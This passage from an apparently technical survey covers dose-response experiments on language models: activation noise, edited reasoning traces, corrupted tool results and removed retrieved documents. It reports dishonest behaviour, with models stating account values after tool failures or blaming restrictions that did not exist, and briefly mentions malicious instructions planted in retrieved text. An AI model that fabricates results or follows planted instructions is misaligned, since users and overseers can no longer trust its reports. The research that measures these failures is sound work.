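Li and colleagues acknowledge that setting a step to zero may put the network in a state unlike any in ordinary use. Strong noise may do the same. If the answer changes, the cause may be general damage to the network, so the change alone doesn't show that the network used that step.

The best reply is to measure unrelated abilities at every dose. In an invented example, an experimenter adds noise to the activations of a trace, then asks the model either to solve the original problem or to answer a question it can answer from memory. Without any trace, the model solves 40% of the problems.

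| Noise, as a fraction of typical activation length | Problems that need the trace | Recall questions after the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 94% |
| 1 | 42% | 81% |
| 2 | 12% | 20% |

Noise at doses between 0.25 and 0.5 lowers accuracy on the problems but barely affects recall. An experimenter can report this range as pharmacologists report a drug's therapeutic window, the range of doses at which it works without serious harm. The 30-point loss at 0.5 is good evidence that the model relies on the trace. At a dose of 2, accuracy is below the no-trace level and recall has collapsed, so the noise is doing much more than removing the trace.

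The width of the window depends on which unrelated ability is tested. Recall may survive noise that would ruin any calculation, so a stricter test would include one-step sums that the model can do without the trace. If the sums fail at the same dose as the original problems, the noise has probably damaged arithmetic in general.

Shafran and Geva used a simpler version of this check. They pushed activations along directions associated with 50 concepts, such as trust or particular places, and had a language model judge the fluency of the resulting text. They set minimum fluency scores and reported results only up to the strongest push that met each one. While fluency stayed at or above 80% of the maximum, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the model's most likely 2.5%. Large shifts to previously unlikely tokens appeared only with stronger pushes, as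 the text deteriorated. Testing only one strong dose could therefore make a direction appear to control behaviour that it never produces in fluent text. Fluency is a low standard, though, because a model can write fluently and still fail at arithmetic.

These tests also need a random change of the same size for comparison, because even a random disturbance can improve performance. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, strengthened features of Gemma-2-9B's activations that they had linked to successful reasoning in English, then gave the model mathematics problems in other languages. In Vietnamese, strengthening the chosen features raised accuracy from 48.2% to 51.8%, but strengthening random features raised it to 52.3%. The chosen features did better than random ones in Korean, where they raised accuracy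 from 49.2% to 52.4% and the random ones lowered it to 46.8%.

Song and colleagues also suppressed three sets of chosen features while the model worked in English. Accuracy fell from 56.9% to between 50.2% and 54.0%. Suppressing random features also lowered it, to about 55%, so part of each drop came from the disturbance itself rather than the choice of features.

### Compensation inside the network

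A flat curve can wrongly suggest that the model doesn't normally use an activation, because other parts of the network may make up for the missing activation and keep the answer the same. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to cope with losses.

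McGrath and colleagues also found that some late layers lower the score of the most likely token. If removing an earlier component makes that token less likely, these layers may lower its score by less, which would restore part of the score without a dedicated backup.

Suppose a component adds 4 points to the correct answer's logit, and the later layers contribute 3 points more when it is missing. Removing the component then lowers the logit by only 1 point. Holding the later layers at their original outputs would reveal the full 4-point drop, just as holding later steps fixed isolates the direct effect of an edited step. The experimenter can also remove the component and its likely substitutes together. If the answer changes only when all of them are removed, the flat curve came from compensation, as it can when the text states a result twice.

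*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) found something similar in reasoning traces. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b a set of 256 additions of three-digit numbers, each with a trace in a standard format. For 111 + 435, the trace included "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641 next. For this step, the model followed the change in only 21.1% of cases, which would normally suggest that it made little use of the number.

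Kang and colleagues then left the text alone and patched in the activation for the changed number, one layer at a time. The model mostly followed the change when they patched layers 5 to 19, but mostly gave the original sum when they patched earlier or later layers. How important the step looks therefore depends on the layer. The researchers suggest that early layers detect the inconsistency and the model then shifts its attention away from the changed number. A patch in the middle layers comes too late to trigger this shift. A patch near the top probably fails because later tokens have already read the original number from lower layers.

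To test the role of attention, the researchers forced the model to use attention patterns recorded from other additions. The model followed the changed number in 73.3% of cases when the patterns came from unaltered traces, but in only 14.7% when they came from traces with a similar change. Both conditions used patterns from other additions, so that alone can't explain the difference.

This is good evidence that the text edit changed how the model read its trace, and that the 21.1% underestimates how much the model ordinarily relies on this number. The 73.3% is also an imperfect measure of that reliance, because fixing the attention can itself disrupt the model's processing. At the step where the trace states the final sum, the model was less likely to follow the change with either kind of borrowed attention pattern than with the text edit alone.

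Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane had found the reverse, with text edits changing the answer more often than patches did. Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. A model can work out from the numbers that 111 + 400 isn't 611, whereas a swapped name in a chain of invented facts is wrong only because it contradicts the prompt.

The number of changed positions mattered as much as the layer. The trace contains 511 twice, once as the result of the first sum and once as the start of the next. Changing only the first copy led to the new sum in 9.4% of cases, changing only the second in 21.1%, and changing both in every case. The model seems to have used the number when the copies agreed and relied on the original question when they didn't. A curve with only the first two results would have greatly understated the model's reliance on 511.

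Interventions can also make an unused activation look important. Kang and colleagues cite work by Satchel Grant and colleagues on divergent representations, which are internal states that an intervention has moved away from those the network normally produces. They also cite an experiment by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues in which changing a representation that normally had little influence activated a dormant pathway and altered the output. Measuring unrelated abilities might not reveal this, because the pathway may affect only the behaviour under test. A better check is to compare the altered activations with those from ordinary runs at each dose, and to give less weight to effects that appear only once the two no longer overlap.

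## Corrupting and withholding tool results

Tool results come from outside the model, so an experimenter can change them without editing anything the model wrote. The model decides to call a tool, writes the call and receives a result, and each step allows a different kind of dose. The table uses the earlier example of a model that sends 4,817 × 263 to a calculator and gets back 1,266,871.

| Part of the call | Possible dose | In the example |
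|---|---|---|
| Decision to call | Share of calls that the experimenter blocks | The calculator never runs |
| Call text | Number of wrong arguments, or how wrong they are | The calculator receives 268 instead of 263 |
| Returned result | Share of the result removed, or size of an inserted error | The model receives 2,533,742, twice the true product |

A tool called with a wrong argument returns a correct answer to a different question. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested one dose of this on simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. After a model wrote its first call, Gurram replaced one argument with a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London, and then ran the tool. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% in the clean runs to 74.5% in the altered ones. Because the clean rate was already 52.4%,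 the rise could not have exceeded 47.6 points.

Two models showed no effect because they seldom received the dose. One rarely ran its tools, and the other mostly wrote calls that the tools rejected. In pairs where the altered call ran without errors, the error rate rose by 44.7 points. Gurram treats that figure as descriptive because the pairs were selected by what happened after the change. The scoring method also affected the result. A panel of three language models judged the same answers against reference texts and found an overall rise of only 2.5 points, probably because those texts described the task without giving the correct answer.

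When a tool result is long, the experimenter controls how much of it is available but not how much of it the model reads. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compares agents that received whole reports from a geochemistry simulator, some more than 800,000 characters long, with agents that received a table of contents from which they could open sections. Both groups computed the correct value about equally often, but the agents with the table of contents gave it as their answer less often.

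### Wrong numbers from a code executor

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, varied the size of an error directly. They tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a code executor, which runs Python programs that the model writes. For the executor, they used 300 arithmetic problems, 50 for each of six operations, and replaced every number o in the program's output with

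o′ = s × o × rᵈ, where r = 1 + p/100.

The number p sets the size of the error, d (1 or −1) makes the result larger or smaller, and s (1 or −1) keeps or reverses its sign. With p = 50, a true result of 200 becomes 300, 133.333, −300 or −133.333. The researchers drew p at random between 1 and 100 in one condition and between 101 and 10,000 in the other, and balanced the four combinations of direction and sign across the problems.

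They report an adoption rate, which is how often the false content appears in the final answer when a tool has returned it. They also report an override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

Adoption alone doesn't show whether the model needed the tool. A model that can't work out a logarithm has nothing better to report than the executor's figure, so adopting a wrong one is hardly a fault. The override rate counts only cases where the model could have answered without the tool but reported the false result instead. The table shows averages across the 14 models.

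| Tool | Change to the result | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code executor | Error with p from 1 to 100 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor | Error with p from 101 to 10,000 | 24.5% | 22.7% |
| Web search | Plausible false answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Document summariser | False claim replaces a true one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
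| Document summariser | False claim joins the true ones | 27.3% | 19.9% |

The adoption and override rates are close for the executor because the models solved 85.3% of the arithmetic problems unaided. They can differ more in web search. Adoption of plausible false answers rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to know. The override rate rose only from 53.9% to 56.1%, so most of the rise in adoption seems to come from the models' greater need for search results.

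The override rate can still include questions that the model doesn't know. In an additional test with four-option questions about long documents, Yang and colleagues found that seven models averaged 40.3% accuracy without the tool, and the override rate was 91.9%. Suppose a model knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest independently on each attempt, which gives 40% accuracy. It would guess right at least twice in three attempts on 10/64, or 16%, of the questions it doesn't know. Lucky guesses would then make up about 38% of the questions that count towards its override rate. Requiring more correct attempts would reduce this share.

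### What counts as a larger dose

Adoption of the executor's errors fell by only 11 points between the two size conditions, although the typical error was far larger in the second. The researchers drew p evenly on a logarithmic scale, so its median rose from about 10 to about 1,000. Some models reacted far more than others. Adoption fell from 52.2% to 26.8% for Qwen3-30B and from 8.3% to 0.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but only from 60.4% to 54.7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Two conditions give only two points on a curve, but grouping the problems by p would add more.

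p is the percentage error only when the corruption increases the number. At p = 100, the executor's output either doubles, an error of 100%, or halves, an error of 50%. At p = 10,000, a reduced output is only 99% too small. Plotting adoption against log r treats doubling and halving as equal steps.

Reversing a result's sign affected whether models adopted it more than the size of the error did. In the condition with smaller errors, models adopted 56.3% of the results that kept their sign and 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. Adoption also varied greatly with the operation.

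| Operation | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Modulo (remainder) | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Division | 36.6% | 36.4% |
| Multiplication | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| Exponentiation | 48.0% | 43.8% |
| Logarithm | 57.1% | 57.7% |

On exponentiation, seven of the 14 models had adoption rates between 48% and 50%. We would expect this if they accepted nearly every wrong number that kept its sign and rejected nearly every negative one. The models apparently caught almost no errors other than reversed signs, which are easy to spot because a power of a positive number can't be negative.

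Even when the wrong result had the correct sign, models adopted it 20.5% of the time in addition and 64.4% in multiplication. The researchers drew error sizes the same way for both operations, so the gap is probably because wrong sums are easier to notice than wrong products. If dose is meant to represent how visible an error is, a 20% error is therefore a larger dose in addition than in multiplication.

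The difficulty is clearer with the search results. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible false answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The invented answer was "Teslan Fengrave", and the unrelated one was "11", which answered a different question. Another model rewrote the search results so that each false answer fitted the surrounding text. All three answers are equally false, so falsity can't be the dose. Adoption was 68.0% for plausible answers, 12.6% for unrelated ones and 36.9% for invented ones. In that order, which is how the researchers number the conditions, adoption seems to dip and then partly recover, but it falls steadily if the last two conditions are swapped.

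The experimenter has to define the horizontal axis before either shape can be interpreted. Choosing the order after seeing the results guarantees a smooth curve. It is better to measure plausibility first, for example from human ratings or from the probability that the model assigns to each false answer before it searches. ClashEval, an earlier test of altered documents, related the model's errors to the size of the alteration and to the model's prior confidence. The summariser conditions don't form a scale either, because a model may leave out an added claim to keep its summary short.

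More capable models still had this problem. On a subset of 90 search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted 49–59% of the plausible false answers they received. Their override rates were 33–40%, though these rates rely on only one attempt without the tool to establish what each model knew.

### Keeping only the call or only the result

Yang and colleagues found that six models adopted wrong numbers far more often when the numbers came from a tool the models had called. They presented the tool executor's wrong numbers in three ways. On average, the models adopted the number 40.2% of the time when it came from the tool, 1.8% when the user stated it and 3.8% when it appeared under a heading marked as context. When the number was correct, accuracy was 3.2 points lower if it came from the user than if it came from the tool, which suggests that the models mostly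 ignored the user's number and did the calculation themselves.

The researchers caution that these conditions also differ in tool access and in the structure of the interaction. For instance, the tool prompt told models to use the executor, so the 38-point gap is not the effect of the source alone. Web search had no such gap, with 75.4% adoption from the tool and 77.4% from the user.

An experimenter can separate the effect of a tool call from the effect of its result by taking a finished run and deleting one or the other. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *With Tools or Because of Tools?* with DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that answer questions about images by writing code to crop, measure or otherwise process them. In the call-only condition, they kept the code and replaced its result with an empty placeholder. In the result-only condition, they deleted the code and kept the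 result. In both conditions, the agent then gave its final answer. They also ran each agent with an instruction not to write code.

The table shows how often DeepEyesV2 was right or wrong on the same questions as in its ordinary runs.

| Task | No tools | Result only | Call only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world images | 82.9% | 82.8% | 90.0% |
| Text in images | 90.7% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Charts | 83.3% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
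| Mathematics and logic | 76.8% | 77.7% | 82.9% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the format of the call accounts for much of DeepEyesV2's behaviour with tools. But the code in a call may also contain information that the model can use when the result is missing, such as the lengths it read from a geometry diagram and the formula it chose. Replacing the code with an irrelevant program of the same length would help to separate the effect of this content from that of the format. The result also mattered on some tasks. On MathVerse, a set of problems with diagrams, DeepEyesV2 scored 52.2% normally, 48.0% with only the call and 40.2% with only the result.

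For Thyme, result-only runs matched the ordinary runs slightly better than call-only runs did, and both matched on more than 95% of questions outside mathematics and logic. This is weak evidence about how Thyme uses results, because Thyme seldom called a tool and neither edit can change a run without a call. On the same benchmarks, the researchers found 804 runs with a tool call for Thyme and 28,144 for DeepEyesV2.

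The study's headline figures concern whether the agents needed their tools. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% could also be solved by either the same agent without tools or a separate model trained without tool calls. For Thyme, the share was 96.0%. Including the separate model raises these figures, but its success doesn't show that the agent could have solved the problem without tools. The researchers' results for individual benchmarks imply that DeepEyesV2 could solve about 85% of these problems without tools, and Thyme about 91%.

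The averages also hide some large losses. On TreeBench, a test of visual reasoning about natural scenes, DeepEyesV2 without tools missed 46.5% of the problems it had solved with them. Repeating the run with tools would show how much of this loss is chance, since a second run would probably miss some of those problems too. An agent that can solve a problem without tools may still rely on a tool's result when it gets one, as the override rates show.

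### Blocking calls and returning nothing usable

Truncation can be adapted to tools by forcing the model to answer just before and just after each call. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) did this for 15,782 calls by Qwen3-VL-30B, which had six image tools, including a text reader and an object detector. The tool's result turned a wrong answer into a right one in 11.8% of calls and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.9%, a net gain of about two correct answers per hundred calls. The other 78.3% of calls did not change whether the answer was correct.

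A call with no immediate effect may still matter later, for example by locating an object that the next call enlarges, so Liu and colleagues warn that their labels are not causal estimates of a call's value. They used the labels to train a small classifier, also called ToolGate, that blocks calls it predicts will be unhelpful. Trained on other datasets, the classifier cut completed calls from 2.73 to 1.00 per question, while average accuracy went from 70.8% to 71.2%.

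The model evidently didn't need most of its calls, but the classifier chose which ones to block, and blocking 63% at random might do more harm. A dose-response test would block random sets of calls at several rates, from none to all. The gap between the resulting curve and ToolGate's result would measure how much the classifier's selection helped.

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the model a false detector report that an object in the picture was absent. The model's probability that the object was visible was 0.142, compared with 0.993 after a true report. Telling the model to distrust reports that contradicted the image raised the first probability only to 0.461.

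An experimenter who blocks a tool call still has to return something, and the form of that reply can change what the model does. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) in effect ran a test at zero dose. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. They forced it to call the tool and made every call return an unusable result, so any current balance the model then stated could not have come from the tool.

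Under a typical deployment prompt, 14.1% of responses were dishonest, which the researchers defined as giving a value without a warning or blaming a restriction that did not exist. The rate depended almost entirely on how the tool failed. The researchers used 86 questions for each kind of failure.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Server error or timeout, marked as an error | 0% |
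| Text cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Empty result | 8.1% |
| Result without the required field | 14.0% |
| Outdated or expired result | 18.6% |
| Unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| Redacted value | 45.3% |

The last six had the status "ok". Sethi and colleagues count a response as fabricated if it repeats unreadable characters as the answer, so their fabrication rates include copying as well as invention. An outdated result may also contain a real, older value, which makes it a poor zero dose. Even so, the choice between an error message and an empty reply can change the baseline of a dose-response curve. This applies to the empty placeholder in the call-only condition, because an agent may take it to mean that the tool found nothing.

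Prompts can also change the baseline. When Sethi and colleagues required the model to write, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded, dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Comparing models at zero dose therefore requires keeping both the failure message and the prompt fixed.

### Repeated calls as a changing dose

An agent that doubts a result can call the tool again, check the result another way or change its plan. The results it receives next then depend on how it responded to earlier ones.

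Agents in the study by Yang and colleagues often made more tool calls when results were wrong, especially with the code executor. When the thinking version of Qwen3-235B adopted a wrong number from the executor, its final reasoning mentioned a conflict 96.0% of the time and the correct value 64.2% of the time. The researchers had fixed the error factor for each problem, so running the same code again returned the same wrong number, which the agent could mistake for confirmation. If each call had drawn a new factor, two runs of the same code would have returned different numbers and exposed the fault.

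Agents assigned the same factor can also receive different doses, depending on their plans. Suppose the executor multiplies every number it returns by r = 1.5. An agent that solves the problem in one call gets an answer 50% too high. An agent that copies a returned number into a second program that multiplies or divides it gets an answer 125% too high, because the factor is applied twice. An agent that tests the executor with 1 + 1 gets 3, which reveals the error.

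Doses defined as a failure rate depend on the number of calls in another way. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) varies the failure rate per tool step, λ, from 0 to 0.5. If failures are independent, an agent that makes n calls meets at least one with probability

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

At a per-call fault rate of λ = 0.2, the chance of at least one fault is 20% for one call, 67% for five and 89% for ten. Longer tasks therefore receive a larger dose at the same λ, and an agent that retries after a failure increases its dose further. The effect also depends on whether a retry can succeed, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) specifies for each fault. A timeout that clears on the second attempt only delays the agent, while a permanent fault keeps it from getting the information at all.

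In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) modelled faults on problems users reported with real tools. About 91% of the faults in their mixture were permanent. Two gpt-oss models, each in three agent frameworks, were run 450 times in total under this mixture. Their average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a drop of 60%. No fault occurred in 55 of those runs, and excluding them raises the drop to 67%.

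The 60% estimates the effect of the assigned condition. The 67% looks closer to the effect of the faults themselves, but the 55 runs are not a random sample. In 17 of them, the agent gave a plausible answer without calling any tool, so it could not have encountered a fault. Plotting the score against the number of faults per run would have the same flaw, because agents that make more calls can encounter more faults, and they may make more calls because the task is hard or earlier calls failed.

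Selecting runs by the tool results they received can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. Yang and colleagues tested an instruction to compare search results with prior knowledge. Among runs in which the search returned the false answer, GPT-5.4-mini's adoption rate fell from 72.0% without the instruction to 56.1% with it. But the instruction also changed which runs received the false answer. On the 316 questions where the model received it both with and without the instruction, adoption fell only from 70.2% to 67.1%. Another 85 questions entered the count only with the instruction, and the model adopted the false answer on 13 of them. The arithmetic results avoid this problem because the researchers kept every scheduled run in the denominator.

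The dose also depends on when the corrupted result arrives. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), wrong results from mathematical tools lowered Claude Haiku's accuracy from 100% to 72.4% and Claude Sonnet's from 100% to 81.5%, with about 30 trials per condition. In 213 of the 221 corrupted trials, the error came on the first call. The other eight all ended in a correct answer, but they came from only two problems, so we can't tell from them whether late errors do less harm. When an error comes early, the agent has more chances to notice it but also more steps in which to build on it.

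Later tool calls may contradict the false result before the agent acts on it, only afterward, or not at all. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that agents in two runs with the same fault and the same outcome may therefore have seen different information. One may have kept a wrong answer despite seeing the correct information, while the other never received it. Researchers can tell these cases apart by recording every result the agent received.

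An experimenter can hold the dose fixed by forcing the agent to answer immediately after the first altered result. This measures the result's direct influence, before the agent can check it. Letting the agent continue measures the total effect, including any recovery, as regeneration does for a reasoning trace. The dose then has to be a rule that covers every later call, such as "return the same wrong number each time" or "corrupt the first result only". These two rules can produce very different curves for the same agent, because another call can correct the error only under the second rule.

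## Removing and altering retrieved context

An experimenter can change how much retrieved text a model receives, or how far the text departs from what the model would answer without it. These are separate doses, and results for one don't predict results for the other. Suppose a model would answer from memory that a drug's maximum daily dose is 20 mg, and a search returns four documents that all give 30 mg. Withholding one, two, three or all four documents shows how many it takes to change the model's answer to 30 mg. Keeping all four but changing their figure to 45 mg or 300 mg shows whether the model still repeats the figure when it is further from 20 mg.

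### Removing random subsets of sources

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimated how much each part of a text contributes to a response. Their method has five steps:

1. Split the text into sources, usually sentences, and save the model's response to the full text.
2. Delete a random subset of the sources, giving each one a 50% chance of staying.
3. Run the model on the remaining text and calculate p, the probability that it would write the saved response.
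4. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and repeat with other subsets.
5. Fit the equation log-odds = b + Σ wᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight wᵢ is the estimated effect of source i.

Log-odds suit a linear equation better than probabilities because they have no upper or lower limit. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises nonzero weights, so sources with little effect usually get a weight of exactly zero. This reduces the number of runs needed and works well if a statement depends on only a few sources, which the researchers found was usually true. In one of their examples, 32 subsets were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

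In this invented example, a model is given three retrieved sources and asked when the Norrby bridge opened. It answers "1931". Source A states that the bridge opened in 1931, source B is the caption of a 1931 photograph of the bridge, and source C is about fishing in the river. C does not affect the answer, so the table omits it.

| Sources present | Probability of "1931" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
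| A and B | 95% | 3 |
| A only | 73% | 1 |
| B only | 27% | −1 |
| Neither | 5% | −3 |

The log-odds average 2 with A and −2 without it, so A's weight is 4. The same calculation gives B a weight of 2 and C a weight of 0. The equation is log-odds = −3 + 4A + 2B, which fits every row. LASSO would shrink the weights slightly.

To test their method, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the sources with the highest weights and measured how much less likely the response became. Using 32 subsets, the method generally did at least as well as rankings based on attention, gradients, textual similarity or deleting one source at a time.

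A large weight shows that a source influenced the response, but the source may not support what the response says. A passage that the model misread can have a large weight, and so can a malicious instruction hidden in the text. When the researchers inserted such instructions, their method ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

The weights do not give a dose-response curve, because the experiment rarely removes only a few sentences or nearly all of them. With 98 sentences and a 50% chance of keeping each, about 95% of subsets contain between 39 and 59 sentences. To draw the curve, the experimenter would need to choose how many sentences to keep and then pick that many at random.

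### Documents that repeat the same fact

Now suppose that source B also states that the bridge opened in 1931. The log-odds are then 3 with one or both documents and −3 with neither. Removing one document at a time therefore gives each an effect of zero, as happens when a trace states a result twice.

Random subsets do better because some of them lack both documents. The log-odds average 3 with A and 0 without it, so A's weight is 3, and so is B's. The two weights add up to the full effect of 6, as Shapley values would. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that calculating Shapley values is feasible only for small numbers of documents.

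The fitted equation still gets the curve wrong, predicting a probability of 18% with neither document, 82% with one and 99% with both, while the true figures are 5%, 95% and 95%. The problem gets worse with more copies. A copy matters only in subsets that lack all the others, so with k copies each weight is 6 × (1/2)ᵏ⁻¹. With four copies, each weight is 0.75 and the total is 3, half the true effect.

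*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often copies of a fact hide a model's reliance on it in long documents with charts and tables. The researchers gave four models six pages at a time and covered either the place a benchmark lists as the answer's source or every place where the researchers had found the fact. The table shows how many correct answers stayed correct. The last column is for facts that the researchers had found in only one place.

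| Model | Listed place covered | Every known place covered | Fact with no known copy, covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% | 11% |

Depending on the model, 41–56% of the answers stayed the same when the researchers covered the listed place but changed when they covered every copy. Covering an equal area of random lines changed only 4–10% of answers, so the amount of hidden text doesn't explain the difference. The results for repeated facts come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, and the researchers deliberately chose questions with copies. But copies are common in some documents. In a separate sample, 14 of 26 questions about financial reports had one.

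GPT-6.1 Sol's 53% probably overstates how often it could answer without the fact. In most of the cases where it still answered a question in the last column, the fact was visible somewhere that the researchers' text search had missed. Yuan and colleagues point out that even perfect covering can show only that an answer depends on a fact, not which copy of the fact the model read.

One remedy is to group similar passages and remove each group together. Saha Roy, Foltyn and colleagues (2024) did this with ten retrieved passages per question in *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data*. After removing a group, they had the model write several new answers and measured how similar these were to the original. They defined the group's contribution as 1 minus the average similarity.

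They then checked whether the passage with the highest contribution came from the web page that contained the answer. It did for 79.1% of 364 questions when they removed passages one at a time and 79.9% when they removed them in groups, a difference of about three questions. This test could easily miss the benefit of grouping, because if two copies come from the same page, either one counts as correct.

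Grouping by similarity can also fail because two passages can have nearly the same wording but different numbers, while a chart and a sentence can state the same fact very differently. Yuan and colleagues instead had a model check whether each candidate passage stated the same fact. Covering the passages that passed this check had 78% of the additional effect of covering every known copy. Covering every block of text that contained the key number or phrase removed the answer at least as well, but it hid three times as much of the page. It also changed 9.5% of the results on facts without copies, compared with 3.3% for covering the checked passages.

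### The context-allocation probe

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, measured reliance on retrieved documents by deleting one at a time. If y is the saved response, q the question and C the set of documents, the score of document d is

a(d) = [log P(y | q, C) − log P(y | q, C without d)] / number of tokens in y.

For example, if deleting a document lowers the log probability of a 20-token response from −10 to −16, the document's score is 0.3. The researchers then set negative scores to zero and rescaled the others so that they added up to 1.

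Each document keeps its original label after a deletion. If the response cites "[4]" and the experimenter deletes document 2, renumbering would turn document 4 into document 3. "[4]" would then become less likely even though the cited evidence was still there, and the test would wrongly attribute that drop to the loss of document 2's content. Deletion also moves later documents forward, so the researchers tried replacing documents with neutral text of the same length. This made little difference to how their measure of use changed with the number of documents.

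To validate the probe, they built sets of documents in which two each contained a different correct answer and the rest were padding. They calculated the AUROC, here the probability that an answer document ranks above a padding document. For comparison, they ranked the documents by similarity to the question, using either shared keywords or embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers.

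When the padding documents were about unrelated topics, both similarity measures scored nearly 1.0 in sets of 24, while the probe scored 0.829. When the padding came from the same search but contained no answer, keyword matching scored 0.444 and embeddings 0.484 in sets of three, no better than guessing, while the probe scored 0.876. The similarity measures separated documents by topic but couldn't identify which relevant documents contained an answer.

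This is strong evidence against using similarity to the question as a sign that the model used a document. The evidence on similarity to the response is more mixed. Liu and colleagues built a system that chose new documents in each round based on which earlier ones the model had used. The probe raised the share of correct answers found by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.5) compared with assuming that the model used every document, while a similarity measure made no detectable difference. But when a language model judged which documents supported a response, similarity agreed with its overall judgements as well as the probe did, and the probe was better only at identifying the main source. In Saha Roy and colleagues' study, similarity to the answer identified the right page 77.2% of the time, close to the 79.1% for removal.

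The AUROC also measures how well the probe finds documents that contain an answer, which may not be the documents the model used. If the model produces an answer from what it learned in training and doesn't use the document that contains it, the probe should give that document a low score.

In sets with redundant documents, the probe's top-ranked documents covered 79% of the answers, compared with about 75% for ContextCite's. A copy can still outrank the padding if deleting it makes the response even slightly less likely, so this result need not conflict with the bridge example. The test was also fairly easy, since a random ranking covered about 65%.

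Liu and colleagues also estimated that the share of documents a model uses is proportional to k^−0.68, where k is the number it receives. Doubling the number of documents would cut the share by 38% but raise the number used by 25%. They attribute the falling share to a basic limit of language models, but the scoring method may explain part of it, because the scores in each set add up to 1. If a document needs a score of at least 0.1 to count as used, no more than ten can qualify, however many the model receives.

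### Scoring a saved response or writing a new one

ContextCite and the context-allocation probe both score a saved response, while Saha Roy and colleagues have the model write new ones. Scoring takes less computation because the model doesn't have to generate text, and it detects changes too small to alter the answer. If a deletion lowers the probability of "1931" from 95% to 73%, the model will usually still write "1931", and an experimenter who looks only at new answers may see no effect.

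However, scoring a saved response requires token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. The score can also change when only the wording does. If a deletion makes the model prefer "It opened in 1931" to "The bridge opened in 1931", the saved response becomes less likely although the answer is the same. Earlier parts of the response can also reveal later ones. If the response mentions 1931 twice, the second mention stays likely after the deletion because the model can read the first. Later steps can preserve the contribution of an edited step in the same way.

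Generating new responses after each deletion shows what a user would see and works with any model, but the experimenter needs several responses per deletion and a way to compare them. General textual similarity is a poor measure for short factual answers, because "opened in 1931" and "opened in 1913" are nearly the same text. Extracting the date and checking whether it changed would be better.

Whether the response is fixed or newly generated also matters when the dose is the number of documents. Liu and colleagues found that models wrote longer, more cautious responses when they received more documents, which lowered each document's score per token. Up to 37% of padding documents then appeared to have influenced the response. When the response was the same at every dose, the rate fell to about the level expected by chance. The 37% may include some real influence, because a model that writes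 a new response can draw on the padding. A fixed response is therefore better for checking the probe, and a new response is better for measuring how extra documents change what the model writes.

### ClashEval and altered values

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) was an influential early test of the second dose, the distance between a document's content and the model's own answer. Wu, Wu and Zou asked six models factual questions, first from memory and then with a document whose answer they had altered. They report 1,294 questions, although the six sets they list add up to 1,278. For drug doses, sports records and news, they multiplied the correct number by ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They moved years by up to a century and made slight, significant or comical changes to names and places, such as changing "Bob Green" to "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

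The first three columns of results cover cases where the model was right from memory and the document was wrong, and the last column covers the reverse.

| Model | Gave the document's wrong answer | Kept its own answer | Gave neither | Adopted a correct document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 16% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 12% | 86% |
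| Llama-3 | 53% | 21% | 26% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 7% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 14% | 84% |

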